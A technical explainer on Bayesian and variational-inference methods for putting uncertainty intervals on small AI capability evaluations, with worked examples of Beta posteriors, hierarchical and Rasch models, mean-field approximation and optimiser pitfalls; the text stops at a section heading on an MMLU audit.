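# Variational inference for small AI capability evaluations, and when mean-field approximations misstate the uncertainty

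## What is uncertain in a small evaluation, and how does a hierarchical Bayesian model express it?

An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Each task is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. Most evaluations end in a single score, such as 80% correct, but a score from a few dozen items could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. An interval around the score shows by how much. Bayesian statistics calculates this interval from a probability distribution over the unknown accuracy, and hierarchical Bayesian models extend the calculation to evaluations whose items fall into groups. These models can take a lot of computation. Variational inference is a faster substitute that searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the exact distribution. The most common family, called mean-field, treats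 the unknowns as independent, which usually makes the reported interval too short but sometimes makes it too long.

Small evaluations are common because good items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several: a mathematics competition with 15 problems, MLE-bench with 75 machine learning competitions, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Running the items also costs money. When an AI model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, a single task often uses hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), according to *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of a statistical framework of the same name. Uncertainty intervals are still rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026)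 cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### One AI model and twenty items

Suppose an AI model attempts n items once each and answers k of them correctly. Its chance of success on an item of this kind is an unknown number p. An evaluator with no reason to favour one value of p over another can start by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely; statisticians call this starting distribution the prior. The probability of k successes in n trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the prior by that expression, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution over p after seeing the data:

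p | data ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters here are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, so 16 correct answers out of 20 give a posterior of Beta(17, 5). Its mean is 17/22, or 77%, and its central 95% credible interval runs from 58% to 92%. Given the prior and the data, p lies inside that interval with probability 95%. The posterior can also be used to calculate the probability that the AI model's accuracy exceeds a threshold in a safety policy. For a threshold of 60%, that probability is about 96%.

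### Why the usual error bars fail with few items

Many evaluators use a different formula. They take the observed proportion p̂ = k/n and report

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large n, because the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. With few items the formula becomes unreliable, mostly because it estimates the spread from p̂. If all 20 answers are correct, the estimated spread is zero and the interval contains only 100%, whereas the Beta posterior gives 84% to 99.9%. At 17, 18 or 19 correct out of 20, the upper end of the normal interval exceeds 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and on a 15-problem mathematics competition.

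These absurd cases are part of a wider problem with coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated data sets. An AI model whose true accuracy is 95% answers all 20 items correctly in about 36% of data sets, and each time the interval has zero width and misses the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of about 64%. At the same accuracy, the Beta interval has a coverage of about 92%, slightly below its target.

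To measure coverage more broadly, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the observed results, also did badly. The Bayesian intervals stayed close to their target coverage at every size, as did the Wilson interval, an older non-Bayesian formula that does not substitute p̂ for the true accuracy when calculating the spread.

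The Bayesian intervals did well partly because of how the test was designed. When the simulated accuracies come from the same distribution that the analysis uses as its prior, credible intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew.

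Arawjo tested simulated pass rates from 2% to 98% and small random samples of real benchmark results, and reached a similar conclusion. Wilson and Bayesian intervals kept good coverage, while bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all cases with fewer than 100 items. An evaluator therefore doesn't need an elaborate model to put an interval on a single accuracy from unrelated items. For 16 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 58% to 92%, which matches the Beta interval to the nearest percentage point. A hierarchical model becomes useful when trials are repeated, items fall into groups, or several AI models take the same test.

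### Two meanings of accuracy

So far p has stood for one accuracy shared by all items. In practice some items are harder than others, so item i has its own success probability pᵢ, and a score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is expected accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions, which is the plain average of the pᵢ. Generalised accuracy is expected accuracy over the wider population of questions that the benchmark's items represent.

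The two need different intervals. Let n be the number of items and m the number of trials on each. Write W for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary between trials on the same item, and B for the variance of pᵢ from item to item. The average score then has the following error variance:

- for benchmark accuracy: W / (nm)
- for generalised accuracy: B / n + W / (nm)

Running more trials per item shrinks W/(nm) but does not change B/n, because repeating the same items doesn't show how the AI model would do on new ones. Suppose half of the items are easy (pᵢ = 0.95) and half are hard (pᵢ = 0.25), so B is 0.1225 and W is 0.1175. With 20 items and one trial each, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 11.0 for generalised accuracy. Ten trials per item reduce the standard error to 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy, but only to 8.2 for generalised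 accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (physics, chemistry and biology questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, but extra trials per item or a statistical model of the items can narrow the intervals. There can therefore be strong evidence that two AI models differ on a given benchmark but only weak evidence that they differ on questions of that kind in general.

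A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same layered structure as the generalised linear mixed model in the NIST study, and adds a prior for every unknown. The NIST model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, but it required more assumptions. It also separated between-question variance (B) from within-question variance (W). A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about small tables, the results were fairly consistent from trial to trial but varied a good deal between questions, while on judging whether arguments are logically valid, the pattern was reversed. Additional trials would therefore narrow the generalised interval more for the logic task than for the table task, even though the average scores are about the same.

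### Building the hierarchical model

A hierarchical model gives each item its own success probability and treats these probabilities as draws from a shared distribution, so that the results on one item inform the estimates for the rest. The lowest level describes the trials on a single item:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the number of correct trials on item i, m is the number of trials, pᵢ is the chance of success on each trial, and ~ means "has the distribution".

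The next level describes how items differ on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has a logit of 1.39, and 95% has a logit of 2.94. Logits can take any real value, so any sum of effects on this scale converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, and no interval can extend past 100%.

logit(pᵢ) = μ + eᵢ, with eᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ₁)

Here μ is the AI model's overall level, and eᵢ is how much easier (if positive) or harder (if negative) item i is than average. The second argument of Normal is a standard deviation, so σ₁ measures how much items vary in difficulty. The analysis estimates σ₁ along with the other unknowns.

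Many evaluations have further levels. Several questions may concern one passage of text and form a cluster, and several clusters may belong to a domain such as coding. If item i sits in cluster j of domain h, the equation becomes

logit(pᵢ) = μ + dₕ + cⱼ + eᵢ

with cⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ₂) and dₕ ~ Normal(0, σ₃). The cluster effect cⱼ is an unknown that all items in cluster j share, so it moves their results up or down together. The domain effect dₕ does the same for a whole domain, and σ₂ and σ₃ measure how much clusters and domains vary.

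The model still needs priors for μ and the standard deviations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) works with items inside a single group and uses μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5) and σ ~ Exponential(1), a distribution on positive numbers with mean 1. The prior on μ places 95% of its probability on levels between about 5% and 95%, so it rules out very little. Even a modest evaluation, with 40 items in 8 clusters and 2 domains, has 54 unknowns: 40 item effects, 8 cluster effects, 2 domain effects, 3 standard deviations and μ.

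The same fitted model gives both kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the actual items. For generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages over new items, with their effects drawn from the shared distributions. Converting μ directly to a percentage gives neither. If μ corresponds to 80% and item effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits, average accuracy over new items is only about 70%, because very hard items lower the average more than very easy items can raise it.

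### Partial pooling

The shared distribution changes the estimates as well as their intervals. If an AI model answers 9 of 10 items correctly in one domain, analyzing that domain alone gives an estimate of 90% with a very wide interval. Merging all domains gives the overall average and ignores real differences between them. A hierarchical model gives an estimate between these two, a compromise called partial pooling.

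With normal curves on the logit scale the arithmetic is short. Let s² be the sampling variance of the domain's own estimate, σ² the variance between domains, and suppose for now that both are known. The pooled estimate is a weighted average in which the domain's own result has weight

w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

and the overall mean has weight 1 − w. Take an overall mean of 70% (0.85 logits) and σ = 0.5. For 9 correct out of 10, s² is about 1.11 and w is 0.18, so the estimate moves from 90% to about 75%. For 90 correct out of 100, s² is about 0.11, w rises to 0.69, and the estimate is 86%. The interval for the ten-item domain also narrows, from roughly 53–99% to 55–88%, because the other domains have supplied information about it.

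That gain depends on the assumption that the domains are draws from one distribution, which evaluators can check against their data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had help from an AI model with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. It fitted some models that treated the tasks independently and others that partially pooled them. Cross-validation, which scores each model on how well it predicts results held back from the fit, favoured a pooled model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

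Evaluators can also use the interval's width to decide when to stop testing. Pilditch built a tool that stops collecting trials once the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in the validation runs. Across nine settings with about 200 items and ten planned trials per item, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval that was too narrow would stop the testing too early.

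### When every AI model meets every item

In the model above each item belongs to one cluster and each cluster to one domain. AI models and items relate differently. On most benchmarks every AI model attempts every item, an arrangement that statisticians call crossed. Item response theory, which grew up around educational testing, is the standard treatment. In its simplest form the probability pₐᵢ that AI model a answers item i correctly satisfies

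logit(pₐᵢ) = θₐ − bᵢ

where θₐ is the ability of AI model a and bᵢ is the difficulty of item i. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%, and an AI model whose ability is one logit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. A common extension multiplies the difference by a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply an item separates strong AI models from weak ones. In the hierarchical version, abilities come from one shared distribution and difficulties from another.

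The predictions depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to every θₐ and every bᵢ leaves them unchanged. The analyst therefore has to anchor the scale, for example by giving the difficulties a prior centred on zero.

In the NIST study, difficulty estimates showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for AI models. Difficulty estimates also allow shorter tests, because an evaluator can pick the items that are most informative about a given AI model. Pilditch cites work that reduced the number of items by up to 90% in this way, but notes that this approach typically needs a bank of items with difficulties already estimated, which a new benchmark may not have. An evaluator can also shorten a test by choosing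 a small representative subset. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 100 selected questions with an average error under 2%.

### HiBayES as an example of practice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a software package based on hierarchical Bayesian models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the package as particularly suited to evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and demonstrate it on three use cases.

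In one use case, the authors estimated the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. They fitted a hierarchical model with a logit link and a shared distribution over the two domains. The posterior mean was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all items is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, whereas the overall hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain estimates.

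Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow here, but their example supports this point less well because they compare one standard error with a 95% credible interval. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 44% to 50%, almost exactly what the hierarchical model gives. This agreement is expected with thousands of items. In this example, the benefit of the hierarchical model is in how it treats the overall score.

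Another use case compares the same model with GPT-4o on four sets of items. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (47–53% against 34–40%), and on the reading benchmark BoolQ (80–83% against 75–78%). Conventional tests gave the same result. The authors propose that two AI models perform differently if their intervals do not overlap, and equivalently if one interval lies inside the other. The rule for equivalence is risky in small evaluations. An AI model with 5 correct out of 10 has an interval from about 23% to 77%, which contains the interval of one with 140 correct out of 200 (63% to 76%). Scores of 50% and 70% would then count as equivalent only because one evaluation was so small. It is safer to compute the posterior distribution of the difference itself, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

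The use case closest to a small evaluation uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a given AI model either passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the data better than one that allowed less variation between tasks. In the terms of the NIST study, B was large and W was small, so further repeats would have added little information about other tasks. However, the true answer is not known in any of the three use cases, so they cannot show whether the intervals have the right coverage with 20 or fewer data points.

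### Drawing from the posterior

The Beta posterior for a single accuracy has a formula, but the posterior of a hierarchical model with a logit link does not. Simple methods still work when only a couple of unknowns remain. For a model of clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 values from the prior and weighted each by how well it predicted the data. With 54 unknowns, almost none of those draws would fall where the posterior is concentrated.

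Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the method HiBayES uses, moves step by step through the possible values of the unknowns, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. After many steps, the middle 95% of the values drawn for any unknown approximates its 95% credible interval. Reliable estimates can take thousands of draws and considerable time, because successive draws are similar and each requires a new calculation over the whole data set. Each draw includes a value for every unknown, so the draws together preserve how the unknowns depend on one another.

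## How does variational inference fit such a model without sampling?

Variational inference searches a family of simpler distributions, such as normal distributions, for the one closest to the posterior, and takes the credible intervals from it. According to Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians*, MCMC approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, while variational inference has no such guarantee but tends to be faster. They suggest MCMC for small, expensive data sets and variational inference for large ones or for trying out many models. That advice favors MCMC for a single small evaluation. But speed matters more to an evaluator who recomputes the interval after every batch of trials to decide when to stop testing, and who must then fit the same model many times.

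### Measuring closeness

Write z for all the unknowns in the model, y for the data, and p(z | y) for the posterior. Let q(z) be a candidate from the simpler family. The usual measure of how far q is from the posterior is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(z) − log p(z | y) ]

E_q means the average over values of z drawn from q, and the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise.

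Swapping q and p changes the divergence. Because the average runs over q, the divergence is large when q puts probability where the posterior has very little. It increases much less when q misses a region where the posterior has a lot. Suppose z has three values, A, B and C, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. One candidate puts all its probability on A, and another puts a third on each value. The divergence is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 for the first candidate and 0.91 for the second. The first therefore counts as closer, even though it leaves out half of the posterior probability. The second has a higher divergence because it puts a third of its probability on C, where the posterior has only 1%.

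The opposite direction, KL(p‖q), would reverse the ranking. It is infinite for the first candidate, which gives B zero probability, and 0.36 for the second. But calculating it requires averages over the posterior, which the analyst doesn't have. Variational inference therefore normally uses KL(q‖p), and this is part of why its intervals are usually too short.

### The evidence lower bound

KL(q‖p) also contains the posterior, so the computer can't calculate it directly either. The difficulty comes down to a single constant. By Bayes' rule,

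p(z | y) = p(z, y) / p(y)

The numerator, called the joint density, is the prior multiplied by the probability of the data, and is easy to evaluate at any z. The denominator, called the evidence, is the total of the joint density over all possible values of z. For the hierarchical model with 54 unknowns, that total is a 54-dimensional integral. Putting Bayes' rule into the divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z, y)] + log p(y)

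which rearranges to

log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, y)] − E_q[log q(z)]

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change in q that raises the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds log p(y). The first term of the bound favours values of z that fit both the data and the prior. The second term favours a spread-out q. Without it, the best q would shrink to a single point at the peak of the posterior.

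We can check this with the AI model that got 16 of 20 answers correct. Under a uniform prior, all 21 possible scores are equally likely, so log p(y) is log(1/21), or −3.04. If q is the prior, the bound is −11.51 and the divergence is 8.47. If q is the exact posterior, Beta(17, 5), the bound is −3.04 and the divergence is zero. In a hierarchical model, log p(y) is unknown, so the bound can show which of two candidates is closer to the posterior but not how close either is.

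### The mean-field family and coordinate ascent

Because the mean-field family treats the unknowns as independent, each of its members is a product of separate factors, one for each unknown:

q(z) = q₁(z₁) × q₂(z₂) × … × q_d(z_d)

Each factor can have any shape, so the family can match any single unknown's distribution, but it cannot express a correlation between two unknowns. A looser version groups the unknowns into blocks and makes only the blocks independent of each other. The independence applies only to the approximation, since the model still links the unknowns. The data affect q through the bound.

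The classic way to find the best member is coordinate ascent, which improves one factor at a time while holding the others fixed. The best choice for factor j is

q_j(z_j) ∝ exp( E₋ⱼ[ log p(z, y) ] )

where E₋ⱼ is the average over all the other factors. To see why, call the distribution on the right q_j*. With the other factors fixed, the bound equals −KL(q_j‖q_j*) plus a constant, and this is largest when q_j equals q_j*. No update can therefore lower the bound. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where a similar calculation replaces the pull of many particles on one particle with its average.

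Blei and colleagues compare this procedure with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that draws a random value for one unknown at a time from its distribution given the current values of the rest. Coordinate ascent uses the same conditional distribution but averages its logarithm over the other factors, so it draws no random values.

### Three iterations by hand

Suppose the unknowns are the abilities θ₁ and θ₂ of two AI models that took the same test. Abilities estimated from the same items tend to be positively correlated in the posterior, because if the items are harder than estimated, both abilities are higher than estimated. Let the posterior be normal with means of 1 and 2 logits, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Its log density is

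log p = −[ (θ₁ − 1)² − 1.6(θ₁ − 1)(θ₂ − 2) + (θ₂ − 2)² ] / 0.72 + constant

To update the first factor, average this expression over q₂, whose current mean is m₂. In the middle term, θ₂ becomes m₂. The last term does not involve θ₁, so it joins the constant. What remains is a quadratic in θ₁, so q₁ is a normal distribution, and its mean is where the quadratic peaks:

m₁ = 1 + 0.8(m₂ − 2)

The same steps for the second factor give

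m₂ = 2 + 0.8(m₁ − 1)

Starting with both means at zero and updating m₁ first in each cycle:

| Cycle | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.98 |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 2 |

The first update moves m₁ away from its correct value because it uses a value of m₂ that is far too low. After that, each full cycle multiplies the error by 0.8², or 0.64, and both means converge to the correct values. Each factor's variance depends only on the coefficient of its squared term, so it is fixed from the first update at a value below the true variance of 1.

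Stronger correlation slows the algorithm down. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 10 cycles at a correlation of 0.8 and about 45 at 0.95.

In *Convergence of coordinate ascent variational inference for log-concave measures via optimal transport*, Arnese and Lacker (2024) proved that coordinate ascent converges whenever the posterior is log-concave, meaning that the log density never curves upwards. They also proved that the error shrinks exponentially when the log density curves downwards strongly enough everywhere, as it does in this example and in an item response model with fixed normal priors. A hierarchical model that also estimates its standard deviations generally isn't log-concave, so coordinate ascent may end at any of several solutions. *Wasserstein Contraction of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) extends the theory to some problems that aren't log-concave,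 though its guarantees may hold only near a particular solution. The result can depend heavily on the starting point. When Blei and colleagues ran an image-clustering model from ten random starts, every run ended at a different value of the bound. Analysts can run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the highest bound.

### The automatic version

Coordinate ascent is convenient when the averages in the update have closed forms. With a logit link they don't, because the log probability of a wrong answer contains ln(1 + eˣ), whose average over a normal distribution has no closed form. Analysts used to derive a separate algorithm for each such model. In *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference*, Kucukelbir, Tran and colleagues (2016) introduced a general procedure, ADVI, that needs only the model and the data. They built it into Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian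 models.

ADVI first transforms every unknown so that it can take any real value. A standard deviation must be positive, so ADVI works with its logarithm. An accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, so ADVI can work with its logit. Changing the scale stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the density must be multiplied by a correction factor, the Jacobian. In the earlier example of 16 correct out of 20, the posterior density of the accuracy r is proportional to r¹⁶(1 − r)⁴. The correction factor for its logit x is r(1 − r), so the density of x is proportional to r¹⁷(1 − r)⁵.

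Next, ADVI assumes that the transformed unknowns are independent and normal. Unknown k has a mean m_k and a standard deviation s_k, and fitting the model means finding the best values of these numbers. A draw from q can be written as z = m + sε, where ε is a standard normal draw for each unknown. In this form, which Campbell, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference*, also use, the bound is

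ELBO(m, s) = E_ε[ log p(m + sε, y) ] + Σ log s_k + constant

The distribution of ε doesn't depend on m or s, so the computer can differentiate inside the average. Let g_k be the slope of the log joint density with respect to unknown k at the drawn point. One draw then gives these estimates of the slope of the bound:

- with respect to m_k: g_k
- with respect to s_k: g_k ε_k + 1/s_k

The estimates are noisy but right on average. In the example, g = 17 − 22r, and the algorithm starts at m = 0 and s = 1. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives r = 0.62 and slopes of 3.3 for m and 2.7 for s, so the step would increase both. A draw of ε = −1 gives r = 0.27 and slopes of 11.1 and −10.1, so the step would increase m and reduce s. The true average slopes are 6.0 and −3.5, so the first draw's slope for s has the wrong sign. Over many small steps, the noise mostly cancels out. The best values are m = 1.29 and s =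 0.52. Converted back to percentages, they give a 95% interval of 57% to 91%, compared with 58% to 92% for the exact posterior.

These methods are called stochastic variational inference because they follow random estimates of the slope. Analysts with very large data sets often add a second source of randomness by using a random subset of the data at each step, but there is no reason to do this with a few dozen items.

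Most users never see these steps. Stan uses the mean-field version by default, and its *Variational Inference* recommends one draw per slope estimate as the most efficient setting. In the Python library Pyro, the user supplies a model, an optimiser and a "guide", Pyro's name for q. Pyro can also build the guide automatically. Pyro's *Automatic Guide Generation* describes AutoNormal, which gives every unknown an independent normal distribution with an initial standard deviation of 0.1. The related library NumPyro also has an AutoNormal guide with the same initial value, and its *Automatic Guide Generation* recommends it as a starting point for new models. If the search stops too early, the reported interval may partly reflect that initial 0.1.

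### Abilities and difficulties in a Rasch model

The simplest item response model, in which the logit of success is θₐ − bᵢ, is also called the Rasch model. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, fitted it in Pyro with a separate normal distribution for every ability and every difficulty:

q(θ, b) = ∏ₐ Normal(θₐ; mₐ, sₐ) × ∏ᵢ Normal(bᵢ; uᵢ, tᵢ)

Here mₐ and sₐ are the mean and standard deviation for the ability of AI model a, and uᵢ and tᵢ are those for the difficulty of item i. Four AI models and 40 items give 44 unknowns, so the computer must find 88 numbers. A joint normal distribution with all the correlations would need 1,034. In the hierarchical version, the means and spreads of the two groups are also unknowns, with their own factors.

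Let yₐᵢ be 1 if AI model a answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise. With fixed priors, the bound is

ELBO = Σₐᵢ E_q[ yₐᵢ(θₐ − bᵢ) − ln(1 + exp(θₐ − bᵢ)) ] − (KL divergence of each factor from its prior, summed over factors)

The first part rewards agreement with the answers, and the second keeps each factor near its prior. Under q, the difference θₐ − bᵢ is normal with mean mₐ − uᵢ and variance sₐ² + tᵢ². Each average is therefore a one-dimensional integral, however many unknowns the model has.

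Suppose the prior on ability is Normal(0, τ). Setting the slope with respect to mₐ to zero gives

(number of correct answers) − (expected number under q) = mₐ / τ²

With mₐ = 1.4 and τ = 1.5, the right-hand side is 0.6. If the AI model answered 32 of the 40 items correctly, the expected number under the fitted approximation is about 31.4. The exact posterior satisfies the same equation, with the averages taken over the posterior instead of q. This helps explain why mean-field estimates of ability are often good even when their intervals are not. Lalor and colleagues compared their fit with a standard non-Bayesian one on human test data and found a typical difference of 0.16 logits for difficulties and 0.15 for abilities. They compared only the estimates, so the result doesn't show whether the intervals were right.

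### Three choices that can cause error

A wrong interval can come from the model, the approximating family or the optimiser. If the model leaves out the cluster effects that link questions on the same passage, even a perfect fit gives a wrong interval. MCMC would give the same wrong interval, so agreement between MCMC and variational inference does not show that the model is right.

The approximating family can introduce error through its shape or its factorisation. For 16 correct out of 20 there is only one unknown, so assuming independence adds no error, and the one-point shift in the interval comes entirely from fitting a normal curve to a slightly skewed posterior. In the example with two abilities, the shape is exactly right and all the error comes from ignoring the correlation. The means are still correct in that example, but they may not be when the posterior isn't normal. Kucukelbir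 and colleagues fitted a model of financial volatility that changes over 500 time steps. The mean-field estimates were too low where the volatility was far from its average, while a normal approximation that included correlations matched the MCMC results.

Some methods restrict the variational family further to save computation. In *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*, Wu, Davis and colleagues (2021) train a single function that takes a test-taker's answers and returns the approximate posterior, instead of optimising the approximation for each test-taker separately. They note that this can be less accurate than separate fits, and that the loss of accuracy has to be measured case by case.

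The optimiser can also fail to find the best member of the family. Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) isolated this problem in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings* by using an exactly normal posterior with one unknown. The family contained the exact answer, so any error had to come from the optimiser. With the default settings of PyMC, another Python library, the standard deviation was off by about 5%, and the error persisted for millions of iterations. Using more draws per step, or switching to the common optimiser Adam, removed the bias. NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability had only minor fluctuations on this test.

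A 5% error would turn an interval 20 percentage points wide into one of 19 or 21, which matters little in a small evaluation. A more serious failure can occur in TensorFlow Probability, which does not transform constrained unknowns automatically. Andersen and colleagues found that when a transformation was needed, the program could finish and return meaningless values without an error message.

Stopping rules can also mislead. Stan's *Variational Inference using ADVI* warns that the randomness makes convergence hard to assess. By default, Stan stops when the average or median relative change in the estimated bound falls below 1%. In the documentation's example, the estimate was still moving between about −6.1 and −6.3 in the last few hundred iterations before the run stopped at iteration 1,500. A relative rule also becomes looser as the data set grows, since 1% of a bound near −6 is 0.06,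 but 1% of a bound near −500 is 5. In the 16-out-of-20 example, the bound differed by only 8.5 between the prior and the exact posterior.

A larger family of distributions is harder to search. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) reports that, on its examples, Stan's version with correlations gave much worse posterior means than the mean-field version. The larger family contains every mean-field normal distribution, so its best member has a bound at least as high as the best mean-field one. The optimiser therefore probably caused the poor means.

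No single optimiser works well on every problem. Campbell and colleagues ran 56 optimisers on 1,092 problems, including mean-field fits, and chose a default step size for each optimiser. Adam was perhaps the best overall, but it came first on only about 7% of the problems and in the top ten on about 35%. Most of the optimisers failed on more than 20% of the problems of at least one type. Running a set of five and keeping the best result rarely failed. For a model with a few dozen unknowns, five runs take little compute. The fit with the highest bound is the closest of the five to that model's posterior, provided the differences between the bounds are larger than the noise in estimating them.

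## Where are variational fits used on AI benchmarks, and how much time do they save?

Variational inference entered AI evaluation mainly through item response theory. Researchers wanted to estimate the difficulty of every item in a large benchmark, and their tables of results were too big for the usual software. Most used mean-field fits and kept only the estimates, not the intervals. On tables with millions of answers, variational inference can save days of computing. On a few dozen items, it saves much less time because MCMC typically takes only seconds or minutes.

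### From artificial crowds to py-irt

Lalor and colleagues fitted their Rasch model to find out which training examples are hard for a language classifier. People could not supply enough answers, because a human test-taker usually answers at most 100 questions and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has about 550,000 training examples. They therefore used neural networks as the test-takers, training 1,000 for each task on training sets of different sizes with some labels deliberately corrupted. Lalor and colleagues then trained new classifiers only on examples with an estimated difficulty close to zero, and these classifiers reached very good test accuracy with less than 25% of the training data. The selection used the posterior mean of each difficulty and ignored its variance, so underestimating the variance did no direct harm.

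Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) used a similar fit in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* to find out which benchmarks could still separate strong AI models. They tested 18 AI models, each at five stages of training, on 29 language datasets, which gave 90 sets of answers. Each item had a difficulty, a discrimination and a guessing parameter, and the approximate posterior treated all of these and the abilities as independent. A very wide prior on the item parameters produced degenerate runs, so they switched to a standard normal prior.

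Vania and colleagues used the estimates to calculate each item's headroom score, which is the slope of its success curve at the ability of the best AI model. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, where a stronger AI model has little left to gain. Three reading and reasoning datasets (Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO) had the most headroom, while SNLI had little. When the researchers refitted the data without the strongest AI models, the new scores correlated at 0.955 with the original ones.

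That check shows that the ranking of datasets was stable, but the scores still ignore the uncertainty in the estimates. This shifts the slope slightly, because the slope is a curved function of the gap between an item's difficulty and the best AI model's ability. If the estimated gap is zero, with an uncertainty of one logit, the slope is 0.25 at the point estimate but averages about 0.21 over the uncertainty.

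Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) then released py-irt, a Python library that fits item response models with a single command. Like the 2019 fit, it uses Pyro and a mean-field posterior. It calculates a standard deviation for every ability and difficulty, but the example output file in their paper lists only one number for each, so a user who relies on a file like that can't report an interval.

In the version with wide priors, the standard deviation of each difficulty starts at 1,000 logits, so a run that stops too early can leave these intervals far too wide.

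### Training a question rewriter

Researchers still use py-irt on new AI models. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 AI models answer 2,000 hard mathematics questions and fitted a Rasch model with independent normal distributions. Using the posterior mean difficulties, they paired questions on the same topic and trained a small neural network to predict which question in each pair was harder. They then used its predictions as a reward to train another AI model to rewrite questions in harder forms. The scores of 26 AI models fell by an average of about 22% on the rewritten versions of two mathematics competitions.

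Here too, the variance of the approximation played no part. The bigger issue is that the method ignores uncertainty altogether, so correct variances would help only if the training procedure used them. With 35 answers to a question that about half of the AI models get right, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 1/√(35 × 0.25), or 0.34 logits. If two such questions have estimated difficulties 0.25 logits apart, the one that looks harder has only about a 70% chance of being harder. Li and colleagues reduced the influence of close pairs by weighting each pair by the square root of the gap, but a gap of 0.25 still gets half the weight of a gap of 1.

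### The MMLU audit

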